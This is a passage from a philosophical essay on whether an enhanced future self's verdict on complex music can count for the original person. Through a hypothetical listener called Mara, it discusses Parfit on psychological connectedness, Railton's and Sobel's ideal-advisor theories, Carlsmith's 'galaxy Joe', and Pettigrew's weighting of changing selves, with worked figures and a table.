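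A person can be continuous with someone even if hardly any direct links connect them. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid imagined a general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard. The young officer remembered the flogging, so his memories connect the general to the boy even though no memory links them directly.

The same thing could happen to Mara. Suppose she starts with 1,000 links of the kind that normally last overnight. Each step breaks 2% of her links at random, and she forms new ones to replace them. Then

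share of the original links left after n steps = 0.98ⁿ

Neighbouring stages share 98% of their links. The share that goes back to the original Mara falls below half at the 35th step. It is about 43% after her 42 steps and would be about 36% after fifty. The last Mara is therefore not strongly connected to the first, but each Mara is strongly connected to the next, so continuity holds from first to last. It would still hold after five hundred steps, when almost certainly none of the original links would be left. Nobody would notice this loss by comparing neighbouring stages, just as nobody would notice drift in her values that way.

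Random breakage is a pessimistic assumption, because people tend to forget trivial things, such as a lunch, sooner than important ones, such as a sister. If 400 of the links never break and all the damage falls on the other 600, about 510 of the original links survive fifty steps, just enough for strong connectedness. Which links a step breaks may therefore matter more than how many it breaks.

On Parfit's account, continuity is enough to make the last Mara the same person as the first, provided it has the right kind of cause and doesn't branch. But he thought connectedness was more important, both in theory and in practice.

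### Could Mara survive the change?

Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, draws on Aristotle for an objection to radical enhancement. You might wish your friend the greatest good by wishing that he were a god. But if a god could not be the same person as your friend, you would be wishing for your friend to stop existing and for a god to take his place. By the same reasoning, Mara may be wishing for someone else to replace her.

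This would also affect consent. Walker points out that a person's right to alter herself covers only changes she survives. If the last Mara is someone new, the first Mara consented at most to her own death and the reuse of her body, and nobody asked the new person whether she wanted to exist.

Walker suspects that the objection is persuasive partly because we picture the change as instantaneous. If your friend grew wiser over decades, too slowly for anyone to notice from one day to the next, you would be less inclined to say that he was gone. Even after a sudden change, he might still be the same person. Walker imagines islanders whose two-day-old babies turn into adults overnight, completely fluent in the islanders' language, and asks whether the islanders would be wrong to think that baby and adult are the same individual. He says he can only hint at an answer to the objection.

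Slowness seems less important than Walker's first reply suggests. Going slowly may help Mara keep her links by giving her time to connect each change with what came before. But if forty-two steps break 57% of them, she has lost just as many however long the steps took.

Bostrom thinks additions threaten identity less than losses do. This fits Parfit's way of counting psychological links, since learning to follow a fifth voice need not break any. Bostrom contrasts enhancement with an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, turning into Joseph Haydn. Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills, but Mara could learn to follow two hundred voices and still remember her childhood. It would help preserve her identity if she chose each change freely, went on using her old abilities and kept her friends. Bostrom adds that any standard of identity strict enough to rule out her survival would probably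 also mean that nobody survives growing up, and we do not think it bad for children to grow up.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks great change must be fatal, but additions can overwhelm what was there before. If everything in Mara's mind grew as fast as her hearing, her mind would end up about 55 times its original size, and what she started with would make up less than 2% of it. Every original link could survive and still have little influence on her decisions. Mara would also be growing into a kind of life that nobody knows, whereas children grow into one that many adults already know.

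### Does it matter whether she survives?

Many people feel there must be a definite answer to whether the last listener is Mara. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, asks you to imagine that surgeons replace half your brain with silicon circuits. Someone will wake up with many of your traits, and it seems this person must either be you or not be you. On Parfit's view, the question is more like whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. Once we know what lasted and what changed, we only have to decide what to call the result, and that decision is partly arbitrary.

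Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. In Weir's version of one of his arguments, a technician copies your mind onto a computer. If psychological continuity is enough for survival, you survive as the copy. But if the technician makes two copies, neither can be you, since they are different individuals with equally good claims. It would be strange to treat this as death when either copy alone would have been as good as survival.

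The example is even more persuasive when applied to a verdict. Suppose two copies of Mara complete the last step in separate rooms and both love the music. On Parfit's account, neither is Mara. If only the first copy existed, its report would be Mara's own. But the second copy's existence cannot make the first copy's report worse evidence about the music.

Ernest Sosa does not accept that identity loses its importance if it consists in such links. He compares the case to that of a person who loves cubes and discovers that they are simply solids with six square faces. He thinks this person should start to value such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir replies that someone who prizes amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably prize it less on learning that it is ordinary quartz. The amethyst seems the better comparison if people care about survival because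 they think it is something deeper than a set of links.

The links do have some value. Parfit (1982) pointed out that if we kept our identity but lost all these continuities, we could not act, plan or even think. He was rejecting Richard Swinburne's claim that, if identity is nothing more than these continuities, we should not care whether we live or die. If Mara kept her soul but lost every memory and intention, she could not judge even a simple poem.

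Weir argues that people who value the links have reason to prefer enhancements that preserve them, which means changing human nature as little as possible. Mara has more reason to care about what happens to the final listener if she keeps more of herself, but she may have to give up a good deal of herself to hear the music at all.

### A future she could want

Surviving is not enough to make a future worth wanting. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams discusses a character from a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life and been 42 years old for three hundred years. Bored by everything, she refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams holds that an endless life would be worth wanting only if it were clearly me who lived it and if the life were adequately related to the aims I now have in wanting to go on living. He admits that "adequately related" is vague,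 because people's aims differ.

Blackford reports Martha Nussbaum's suggestion that Williams's fear of boredom may reflect his own temperament. She may be right, but his condition about aims does not depend on that fear. Suppose the last Mara is certainly the same person as the first, is never bored, spends every day with the two hundred voices, and never thinks of anyone else. The first Mara might still see nothing in that life to look forward to. She would have more to look forward to if it also included her sister, or if the music gave her more of what she loves about a fourth voice joining three.

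Her curiosity also connects her to that future, since one of her present aims is to find out whether the AI was right. But this connection is weak, because she could satisfy her curiosity in an afternoon and would then need another reason to want the rest of that life.

Agar thinks that radical enhancement tends to cut people off from what they value, although moderate enhancement need not. According to Blackford, Agar holds that experiences that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. Agar also thinks that a large enough change can make it appropriate for a person to place much less value on things she once valued highly. For example, he fears that people who lived for many centuries might lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love.

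Agar also suggests that radically enhanced people might stop having children with other humans and so become a separate species. Blackford doubts this, and notes that the worry about attachments doesn't depend on it. He is right about the second point, since Mara could lose interest in her sister and still be human.

Taking small steps does not answer Agar, because he measures enhancement against present human levels. A chain of steps that each look moderate to the person taking them will eventually count as radical. John Danaher replies differently, in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that even if people lose access to things they now value, they may be exchanging one set of goods for a better one. This could show that the last Mara has a splendid life, but the first Mara could still ask what that life has to do with her.

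Blackford's own reply is more helpful. He notes that our present values usually include some willingness to let them change, as when people decide to become parents. But parents can learn from other parents, whereas nobody has yet gone through radical enhancement. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancement and taking stock after each stage, which would let Mara stop while she still cared about what she might lose.

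### The convert and the deputy

Someone can remain the same person even when their values change. Saint Paul persecuted Christians before he became one. His values were very different after his conversion, but he was still the same person. He remembered the persecution, and he would still have owed any money he had borrowed before he converted.

Suppose Mara has a friend, Ines, who loves the same songs for the same reasons. When Mara is ill, Ines chooses her concert tickets, and Mara is nearly always pleased. Ines is a faithful deputy, a different person with almost the same values.

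Suppose Mara could choose either a future self with a convert's new standards or an enhanced Ines who still shares Mara's current standards to judge the music. If Mara wants to know whether the music would satisfy what she cares about now, she should choose Ines. The future self could tell her how the music sounds to someone who wants something else from it.

Counting links does not show whether Mara's values survived. Suppose fifty of her thousand links are values. A chain of enhancements that broke only those fifty would leave her 95% connected to the person who started, so she would remember Mara's life almost perfectly but judge it by alien standards. If the chain instead broke everything except those fifty, she would be only 5% connected but have the same values.

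Still, Ines might be a worse deputy than she seems. Two people who have always agreed about songs may disagree about music that neither has heard, because their agreement may rest on different dispositions. A future Mara would have grown out of Mara's own temperament, so she is more likely to respond as Mara would. Being the same person is therefore some evidence of having the same values.

### The Russian's promise

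Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who fears that he will become a convert. He is a socialist who expects to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard the man who asks for her consent as a corrupted later self.

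In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks his wife may reasonably feel that she is still bound, because she made the promise to the young man and his older self cannot release her from it.

The young man has not literally died. His older self remembers the promise, is still married to his wife and still stands to inherit the land. We speak of an earlier and a later self to say that the links between them have weakened. But the wife can feel loyal to what the young man cared about without believing that he is dead.

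Mara could ask her sister for a similar promise. If a later Mara praises the music but no longer cares about her sister, the sister will not treat that praise as Mara's answer. Her sister's promise would be more reliable than one Mara made to herself. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that past commitments are less binding when the connections between earlier and later selves are weaker. A much-changed Mara might therefore say, with some justice, that the first Mara's resolutions hardly concern her. Her sister would not have this excuse, because she has not taken any of the steps.

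The danger is that the Russian may have learned something, perhaps that speculators will cheat the peasants out of the land within a year. His wife would then be enforcing a mistake. She would do better to ask for his reasons, and to hold him to the document if he can no longer understand what he used to care about.

### Do former values still count?

Andrew Franklin-Hall proposes a similar test for people with dementia in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2024). In one of his examples, Ms Bell used to think it very important to keep certain heirlooms in the family, but now that she has dementia, she takes great pleasure in giving them to neighbours. He asks whether her old value still bears on what is good for her.

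Rebecca Dresser thinks a person's former values no longer matter to her good, because she cannot have an interest in something she can no longer care about. Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska think former values can matter, but only once the person's present outlook has lost its authority. For Dworkin, this happens when she no longer has a view of her life as a whole. For Jaworska, it happens much later, when she can no longer care about anything in a sustained way. Franklin-Hall objects that, on Jaworska's view, the heirlooms could stop mattering to Ms Bell's good at 85, because she still cares about other things, and start mattering again at 88, when she can no longer care about anything in that way.

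He thinks we should ask about each value separately. If it would make sense to ask the person why she changed her mind, she is answerable for the change, and her new view replaces the old one. Don, for example, always meant to stay a bachelor but is now a contented husband and father. The old wish no longer moves him, but he can see why it appealed to him. Ms Bell can't understand why she cared about the heirlooms, so she has not revised that value but lost it through disease. It still counts towards her good, alongside the pleasure she gets from giving things away.

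This also fits Parfit's remark about his own past. As a young man he badly wanted to be a poet. Once that desire had gone, he found it hard to believe that it gave him a reason to write poems, though he could still understand it.

Unlike dementia, enhancement should usually preserve or improve a person's understanding of what she used to value. A Mara with a better memory can probably explain why she loved songs at least as well as the original could. On Franklin-Hall's view, she could then speak for herself, even if she no longer cares for songs. But if an implant removed her ability to understand or feel what she used to feel for her sister, that love would still count towards her good, however brilliant she had become in other ways. Knowing the word "sister" and a few facts about her sister would not be enough for Mara to speak for herself about that love, since Franklin-Hall also requires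 emotional understanding.

The test is too easy to pass for people who have changed in the wrong way. Franklin-Hall considers a woman who loses all memory of her past in an accident but can otherwise think normally. She did not choose to abandon her old values, but he holds her answerable for the values she adopts afterwards, because she can reconsider the old reasons. The Mara who went to the clinic with the hidden device might also pass, if she could still say what she used to love about her sister. Franklin-Hall mentions freedom from manipulation as a possible further condition but leaves it aside. Mara would therefore have to apply his test together with the tests for learning.

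### Which relation does a verdict need?

If the music is good for any listener who can follow it, Mara needs only a competent and honest witness. The last Mara could be that witness, but so could Ines or a stranger. Neither identity nor connectedness with Mara would make the witness's report more reliable, though Mara may find it easier to trust someone she knows.

If Lewis is right that the music's value for Mara depends on her own dispositions, the witness must respond to it as Mara is disposed to respond, which requires value continuity. A copy could do that even if it was not Mara, but Mara herself might not if she had been converted to different values.

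Mara needs more if she is deciding whether to live with the music. If identity is all or nothing, she must be the person who hears it, and counting the surviving links cannot prove that she is. On Parfit's view, she can reasonably care less about the last Mara as the connections between them weaken. Williams would also ask whether that life serves any aim she has now, and Franklin-Hall would take into account anything she had lost along the way without ever revising it.

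The answers could differ. Mara might believe an enhanced Ines who tells her the music is magnificent, yet stop her own enhancement at eight voices because the listener at the end of the chain would retain too little of Mara.

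## Why should the enhanced judge's verdict count for the original person?

Suppose the last Mara is the same person as the first, her values grew out of the first Mara's in the right way, and she is telling the truth when she calls the music magnificent. The music could still be good for her but not for the first Mara, just as climbing a cliff can be good for an adult climber but would have been terrible for her as a toddler.

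The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a theory that connects what a better-informed self wants with what is good for the person she started as. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete information about his own body, mind, history and surroundings. He calls the result A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to pursue, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. On this theory,

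x is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want x

Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. In them, A+ advises A instead of choosing for himself. According to the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton chose this form to avoid the mistake of asking only what A+ wants for himself. The answer would suit someone who already knows everything, but A may need things that A+ does not, such as a map when he is lost.

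The last Mara's praise for the music is therefore not yet advice for the original Mara, who can follow only four voices. The last Mara wants to hear two hundred voices every evening and has no use for a lesson on following a fifth. But she might want the original Mara to have that lesson, to take all forty-two steps, or to live quietly with her songs and her sister. Whoever runs the chain should ask the last Mara both whether the music is good and what she would want to want if she woke up tomorrow as the original Mara.

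Even this advice has limits. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that your fully informed self cannot want you to have a desire that would be irrational for you to have. She must have in mind a rational way for you to acquire it, so her advice depends on what she could reliably convey to you. The last Mara cannot convey how the ninetieth voice affects her, but she could tell the first Mara to try a fifth voice, and the first Mara could sensibly take that advice without yet wanting the music.

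### Can one judge know both lives?

An advisor can compare two lives only if she knows what each is like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) borrows Henry Sidgwick's phrase "perfect forecast" for this knowledge, which covers both what would happen in a life and how it would feel. He recalls that he, David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb had doubted that anyone could have one for every life open to her.

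The doubt is easy to miss in everyday cases. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Richard Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him. Brandt suggests he ask whether he would prefer it after "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly confronting his desires with the relevant facts. The professor can presumably imagine working in either city, but Mara's advisor has to know what it is like both to follow two hundred voices and to be content with four.

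Sobel (1994) concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. Gwern outlines Sobel's argument in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*. Like the person facing Dracula, the advisor cannot learn everything from descriptions. She must therefore live the lives herself, and Sobel considers two ways she could do this.

In the serial version, the advisor lives one life after another and remembers them all, so the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, an advisor who has had many kisses can no longer find out what the next one would have been like as a first kiss. An advisor who had spent thirty years with two hundred voices and then tried Mara's present life would compare every song with her memory of something richer. She would learn what that life is like for someone who has lost the richer music, not what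 it is like for Mara.

In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before she lives the next. She can then experience a first kiss as her first, but her judgements may conflict from one life to another. If she gets her memories back at the end, she has to compare the lives using the tastes she has at that moment. Gwern lists two possible replies. Some rule might combine the conflicting judgements into one, but this reply is incomplete until someone states the rule. Or a fully informed person might agree with herself all the way through, but this assumes the agreement that Sobel doubts.

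Rosati makes the problem harder by arguing that to appreciate a life fully, one normally has to be a certain sort of person already. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates this with a contrast. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach does not change your tastes, but choosing whether to spend your life attending to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them determines which sensibilities you develop and which you stifle. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own left to prefer one to the other. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown that such an advisor is puzzling, but not that she is impossible.

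Other replies lower the standard. Gwern reports that Stephen Campbell asked only that the advisor's ranking of lives be accurate, "even if not perfectly precise", like our rankings of ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa thought an advisor could judge a life from facts about it, without adopting its point of view. A commenter on Gwern's post suggested that if well-informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, neither life is better for her.

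Campbell's reply seems good enough for Mara's purposes, since she wants to know whether the new life is far better, not whether it is slightly better. The reply is harder to accept for someone who defines a person's good as whatever the advisor wants for her, because they have to explain what the advisor could be wrong about.

A real chain also happens to avoid part of Sobel's problem. The last Mara lived with four voices before she knew of anything else, so nothing had spoiled that life for her. She needs only to remember it, and recordings and diaries would help. But she never lived the life she gave up, in which she would have gone on with four voices for another forty years and might have married someone from the choir.

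### Why should Mara listen to her?

Even if the advisor can compare the lives, Rosati doubts that the advisor's wishes have authority over the person she advises, because the capacities she needed for the comparison may have changed what she cares about.

Norlin describes an argument about a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor, an enhanced version of herself, needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. Once the advisor has empathy, she wants the person to be kinder. But if the person herself has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. Norlin says that whether ordinary people would care what their advisors want is an empirical question.

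Knowing whether a person would follow her enhanced self's advice would not settle much, because she might ignore a good advisor out of stubbornness or follow a bad one out of vanity. Mara wants to know whether she has reason to listen, and Rosati's example suggests that this depends on what the added capacity changed. An advisor with empathy knows how the person's friends feel, which the person does not. The advisor also cares how they feel, which is a separate change from knowing it. Similarly, Mara could accept the final, enhanced Mara's report of how the voices fit together and still ask why she should share that Mara's enthusiasm.

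Norlin points out that Rosati attacks only theories in which the advisor knows everything about her options. Rosati is willing to rely on what someone would want under "ordinary optimal conditions", when she is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Under those conditions, Mara would be calm and have the AI's facts in front of her, but would otherwise be the same. She would have no trouble accepting her own authority. But she would still hear a railway station, so this theory keeps the advisor's authority but gives up the enhanced hearing that made her worth consulting.

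A later proposal of Rosati's is more useful here. As Sobel describes it, the proposal is based on the desires a person would have under improved conditions that she herself finds authoritative when she is sober and aware. The original Mara would then decide which kinds of improvement count. She might accept a larger memory but refuse anything that directly made her love the music. The last Mara's authority would come from the original Mara's approval of the changes.

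The weak point is the original person, who has to authorise the improvement. Carlsmith (2021) notes that people are torn not only about what they want but also about how they would like to improve, and that they can be wrong about the latter. Someone might happily authorise a change that permanently locked in his present prejudices. If we use his preferences about improvement to judge all his other preferences, we have no way to check whether the preferences about improvement are sound.

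Rosati also objects that these theories identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. This is correct but incomplete. Mara already wishes to be someone her sister can count on, so an advisor who started from Mara would start with that wish, but may no longer have it after forty-two steps.

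The question of authority becomes pressing if somebody wants to enhance Mara against her will on the grounds that the last Mara would be grateful. Such a person might claim that Mara's present judgement is mistaken by a standard her own ideal self sets. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* separates this from the claim that Mara could come to recognise that standard's authority by deliberating from where she is now. Ben-Moshe's example is Mr R., who is paralysed in a riding accident and a few days later asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks he is not himself and wants to refuse his request. Given time to think, Mr R. might come to agree with her, and this possibility makes her interference easier to justify. If he talks things through over a long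 period and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

Some people could recognise their ideal self's authority only after a conversion that bypasses reasoning. Ben-Moshe thinks interfering on behalf of such a self calls for caution, because the person cannot recognise its values as her own. Mara's first steps are like Mr R.'s case, since she can try five voices and think about whether she was missing something. But no amount of thinking would take her from four voices to two hundred. That is a strong reason not to enhance the first Mara just because the last Mara endorses it, though it does not prove the last Mara wrong.

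### Why improve the judge at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges anyone who consults an improved self. His target is subjectivism, the view that something is good for a person because she has the right kind of desire for it. According to Sobel, Enoch compares desires to a watch. You have reason to charge a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If the reading determined the time, the watch would be right even with a flat battery, and charging it would not make it more accurate. Subjectivists think our desires make things good for us, so Enoch asks why they should want to improve those desires first.

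Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. If they go by actual desires, they get absurd results, because people want things that will make them miserable. Going by improved desires gives more sensible results, but the only good reason for the improvement seems to be that there is a right answer independent of what people desire, which subjectivists deny. Enoch exempts those who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many subjectivists do this.

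Sobel's own reply is that the improvement has a simpler purpose, which is to give a person an accurate understanding of what she is choosing. Someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are hopelessly incompatible, wants a marriage that she falsely imagines and cannot have. She can be wrong about what the real marriage would be like even if her desires determine what is good for her.

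Sobel compares this to testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, and they can work without knowing which flavour she is eating. They aren't trying to reach a particular answer, but they have a reason for each precaution, which is that it helps her taste what is there. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would hardly choose an all-knowing advisor, since nobody can say what such an advisor would want. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

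Sobel seems to have the stronger argument about ice cream and marriage, but his reply justifies only some of Mara's steps. It gives her a reason to enlarge her memory if she needs to do so to find out what the music is like for someone who can follow it, but no reason to become more patient or fonder of counterpoint, since those changes affect how she responds to the music and not how accurately she perceives it.

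It also matters which option she is assessing. If she is considering playing the recording tonight, she already has a nearly perfect forecast, because she correctly expects to hear a railway station. The last Mara's delight does not show that she is wrong about this. The option worth forecasting is a whole life in which she takes the steps and then hears the music. Sobel grants that an idealisation loses its rationale to the extent that it cannot promise a perfect forecast, so his worries about serial and forgetful advisors apply here too.

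### Could the music engage Mara?

In "Facts and Values", another paper from 1986, Railton adds the condition that what is good for a person must be able to attract her to some degree, at least if she were rational and aware. Telling her that her good might not attract her at all would be, in Sobel's paraphrase, "intolerably alienating".

Whether the music meets this condition depends on what "aware" means. If it means that Mara is clear-headed and knows all the facts that someone could tell her, the music doesn't meet it, because she has read the score and it doesn't appeal to her. If it means that she has whatever ears, memory and feelings the music requires, the music meets the condition as soon as the last Mara likes it. But on that second reading, almost anything could meet it. Enough surgery could make someone find gravel compelling, and it would be strange to conclude that gravel had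 been part of that person's good from the start.

Sobel's reading of Railton lies between these. He thinks a person is securely connected with her good as long as her actual desires and dispositions would respond if she understood the option better. Butter pecan ice cream suits you if you would like it once you tried it, even if you don't want it now. Enoch thinks only actual desires can connect a person with her good without alienating her. Sobel replies that we happily ask local people which restaurants are good, and that only a weird person would refuse because the desires she would form on hearing the answer felt alien.

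By this standard, the music is most likely to pass if Mara lacks only memory and attention. She already loves the moment when a fourth voice joins three. If a larger memory lets her respond with the same love to the ninetieth voice, she is still the one responding. If she lacks a feeling, the case is doubtful, because her surgeons would have to supply part of what the music engages. And if she needs a new concern before she can enjoy the music, it engages the concern they gave her rather than anything she already had. The steps to two hundred voices may involve all three kinds of change, so the music might pass in one respect and fail in another.

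### Galaxy Joe and the dog

Carlsmith thinks a being who really had "full information" would be more like a god, though philosophers often speak as if an ordinary person could get it by reading a lot. In his essay, he imagines an advisor called galaxy Joe, who is descended from him and has an optimally designed brain the size of a galaxy.

Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe his ideal world, which is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines that seem in some way to flow. The machines are computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He leans towards the puppies, since he can see what is good about them, but galaxy Joe gravely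 tells him this would be a colossal mistake.

By hypothesis, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. But he cannot tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has become an alien with human origins. Mara cannot tell this about the last Mara either, though her chain at least gives her intermediate people to talk to.

Carlsmith then asks what an ant would value if it had full information. One could start with an ant, or a rock, and turn it into a godlike mind, but it would be odd to think that this mind knows what the ant truly values. If you are deciding whether to have your dog Fido put to sleep, should you consult a vastly more intelligent being that used to be Fido? If not, why are humans different? Carlsmith offers this as an uneasy feeling rather than a precise objection.

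Railton's form of the question helps a little with Fido. We would ask the former dog what he wants for a dog, and he might say a painless death or another summer in the sun, but a good vet could have told us the same. The former dog would also have to care about dogs, and having been one doesn't guarantee that.

Unlike Fido, Mara can take part in the process. She can refuse a step, ask for a different one, or say what she hopes to keep. More of the result also comes from who she was at the start, because she has far more concerns than an ant does. An ant has so few that whoever builds the godlike ant has to supply nearly all of its values, so the outcome might depend on the builder but would not depend on which ant was chosen. Still, these are differences of degree. If Mara's surgeons and teachers have to make hundreds of choices that her present values have no bearing on, the last Mara's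 tastes may owe more to them than to her.

Carlsmith finds a less enhanced advisor easier to trust. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and has endless patience, but is not much cleverer than he is and cannot grasp anything that he could not. If this ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. As he imagines the ghost copying itself, changing itself and founding a civilisation, he starts to lose confidence in it. The original ghost is a good advisor except about goods he could not comprehend, which by definition it cannot assess either. Mara needs an advisor who can understand more than that ghost, and must accept some of the doubt that comes with such an advisor.

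### Instrument or author

How much any of this matters depends on what makes the music good, if it is good.

If the value of a piece of music does not depend on anyone's attitudes, the last Mara is an instrument, like a thermometer, and only her reliability matters, as it would for any other witness. Enoch's comparison with a watch then fits, and improving the judge needs no further justification. Rosati's question about authority is also easy to answer, since a thermometer needs no authority over a patient to show that he has a fever. But the last Mara is difficult to calibrate. Doctors can check a thermometer against melting ice, but nobody has a piece of music whose value they know independently of every listener.

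Suppose instead that the verdict makes the music good for Mara, as it would on a theory like Lewis's. Then the last Mara has no further fact about its value to detect. She can still be wrong about what is in the music, but once she has heard it properly, her response determines whether it is good for her. It determines whether the music is good for the first Mara only if the response is also the first Mara's in the relevant sense, and that depends entirely on the continuity between them. If an implant replaced her values along the way, the response makes the music good only for the last Mara.

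The same evidence can support a verdict on one of these views and count against it on the other. Suppose Mara and a man who has always hated music both work their way up to two hundred voices, and both call the piece magnificent. If they are instruments, their agreement is encouraging, like two thermometers with the same reading. If each is supposed to reveal what is good for the person who began the training, their agreement is slightly worrying, because the training may have produced the verdict regardless of their own tastes.

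On a mixed view, the music's beauty is independent of everyone, but its benefit to Mara depends on whether it can engage her. She would then need a reliable judge of the beauty and a judge continuous with herself for the benefit. She probably does not know which view is true, so it would be prudent to want both reliability and continuity, even if caring less about continuity could get her a slightly more discerning judge.

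Carlsmith, by contrast, suspects that there is often no single improved self whose wishes are the true standard. He treats the candidates as advisors whom he may choose to trust more or less. Even if every route led to the same improved self, he thinks he could find it monstrous and reject it. This view lets the first Mara decide how much the last Mara's verdict counts, but gives her no guidance on how much would be sensible.

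### Giving every self a share

Anyone who thinks preferences decide what is better for a person faces a practical version of the same problem when those preferences change. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* observes that if a preference is to break the tie between two lives, we still have to decide which preference.

Simply following the later judgment can go badly wrong. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But if she does conceive now, she will most likely love that child so much that she would not swap it for the healthy one she could have had. She would be glad she hadn't waited, but this seems a poor reason not to wait. The last Mara's gratitude may be a poor reason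 of the same kind.

Pettigrew proposes to give every self a share in the decision. A person should use her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but judge each outcome by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value it. The weights add up to one. If we leave out past selves and uncertainty, and w is the original person's weight, then

score of a life = w × original person's rating + (1 − w) × enhanced judge's rating

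Suppose the original Mara rates the new life 2 and her old life 6, and the enhanced judge rates them 9 and 4.

| | Original's rating | Enhanced judge's rating | Score with equal weights | Score with 0.7 on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New life | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Old life | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5.4 |

Mara should take the steps if the weights are equal, but stay as she is if the original's weight is 0.7. The two lives tie when the original's weight is 5/9 (about 0.56), so a fairly small disagreement about the weights can reverse the decision.

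Mara might weight each self by how closely it is connected to her now. In the earlier example, where each step broke 2% of her links at random, the last Mara kept about 43% of them. Weighting the two selves 100 to 43 gives roughly 0.7 and 0.3, which favours the old life. But those links include memories and habits as well as values. If her values survived better than her memories did, the enhanced judge arguably deserves more weight. The doctors who asked the Dutch patient to choose with the current off in effect gave his unstimulated self a weight of one. If Mara did the same for her present self, she would be ignoring the enhanced judge, the only one who has heard the music.

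The table also includes a rating that Pettigrew would leave out, the enhanced judge's 4 for the old life. His formula counts only the ratings of selves who live through an outcome, and if Mara stays as she is, the enhanced judge will never exist. If the unenhanced Mara kept rating her old life at 6, it would score 6 whatever the weights. The new life would still score 5.5 with equal weights, so it would now lose. It would win only if the original's weight were below 3/7, or about 0.43. Railton would count the enhanced judge's low rating of the old life even if she never existed, since his advisor is always imaginary. The choice between these two ways of counting can therefore decide whether Mara goes ahead, even when everyone agrees about the weights and the ratings.

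These sums all assume that the two Maras use the same scale. Pettigrew compares the problem to averaging temperatures when some readings are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. In decision theory, multiplying all of a person's ratings by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves her preferences unchanged. Halving the enhanced judge's ratings and adding 2 therefore turns her 9 and 4 into 6.5 and 4 without changing her preferences. But the equal-weight scores in the table become 4.25 for the new life and 5 for the old, so the decision now favours the old life.

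Mara could try to calibrate the scale against experiences that she doesn't expect the steps to change, such as a toothache and an afternoon with her sister. If she rates these the same before and after the steps, her other ratings may be comparable. But a scale can easily stretch, as it did for the patients who rated the same pain lower after having kidney stones, and it might stretch a long way for a listener with a vastly larger range of pleasures.

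Pettigrew also found that his method can give different answers to the same question, depending on how much detail the person uses to describe the outcomes. In an invented example, he is deciding whether to adopt a child, Sophie. If he describes the outcome only as becoming her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, adopting scores 0, because his later selves would come to value one kind of child more and the other less as they learned about her. He solves this by describing each outcome in enough detail to include everything that any of his past, present or possible future selves cares about.

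Mara cannot do this by herself. The enhanced judge may care about a quality of the music that the original person has no concept for, and the scores are meaningless unless the description includes that quality. Someone who had taken more steps could add it, but Mara would then be relying on that person before she had decided how much weight such a person's judgment deserves.

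## Would different routes agree, and what checks could a chain include?

Mara would be taking the word of an enhanced judge who reached two hundred voices by one particular route. If the judge had studied jazz before Bach, or had an implant before her lessons, she might have reached a different verdict. A chain is path dependent if the final verdict varies with the order or kind of steps.

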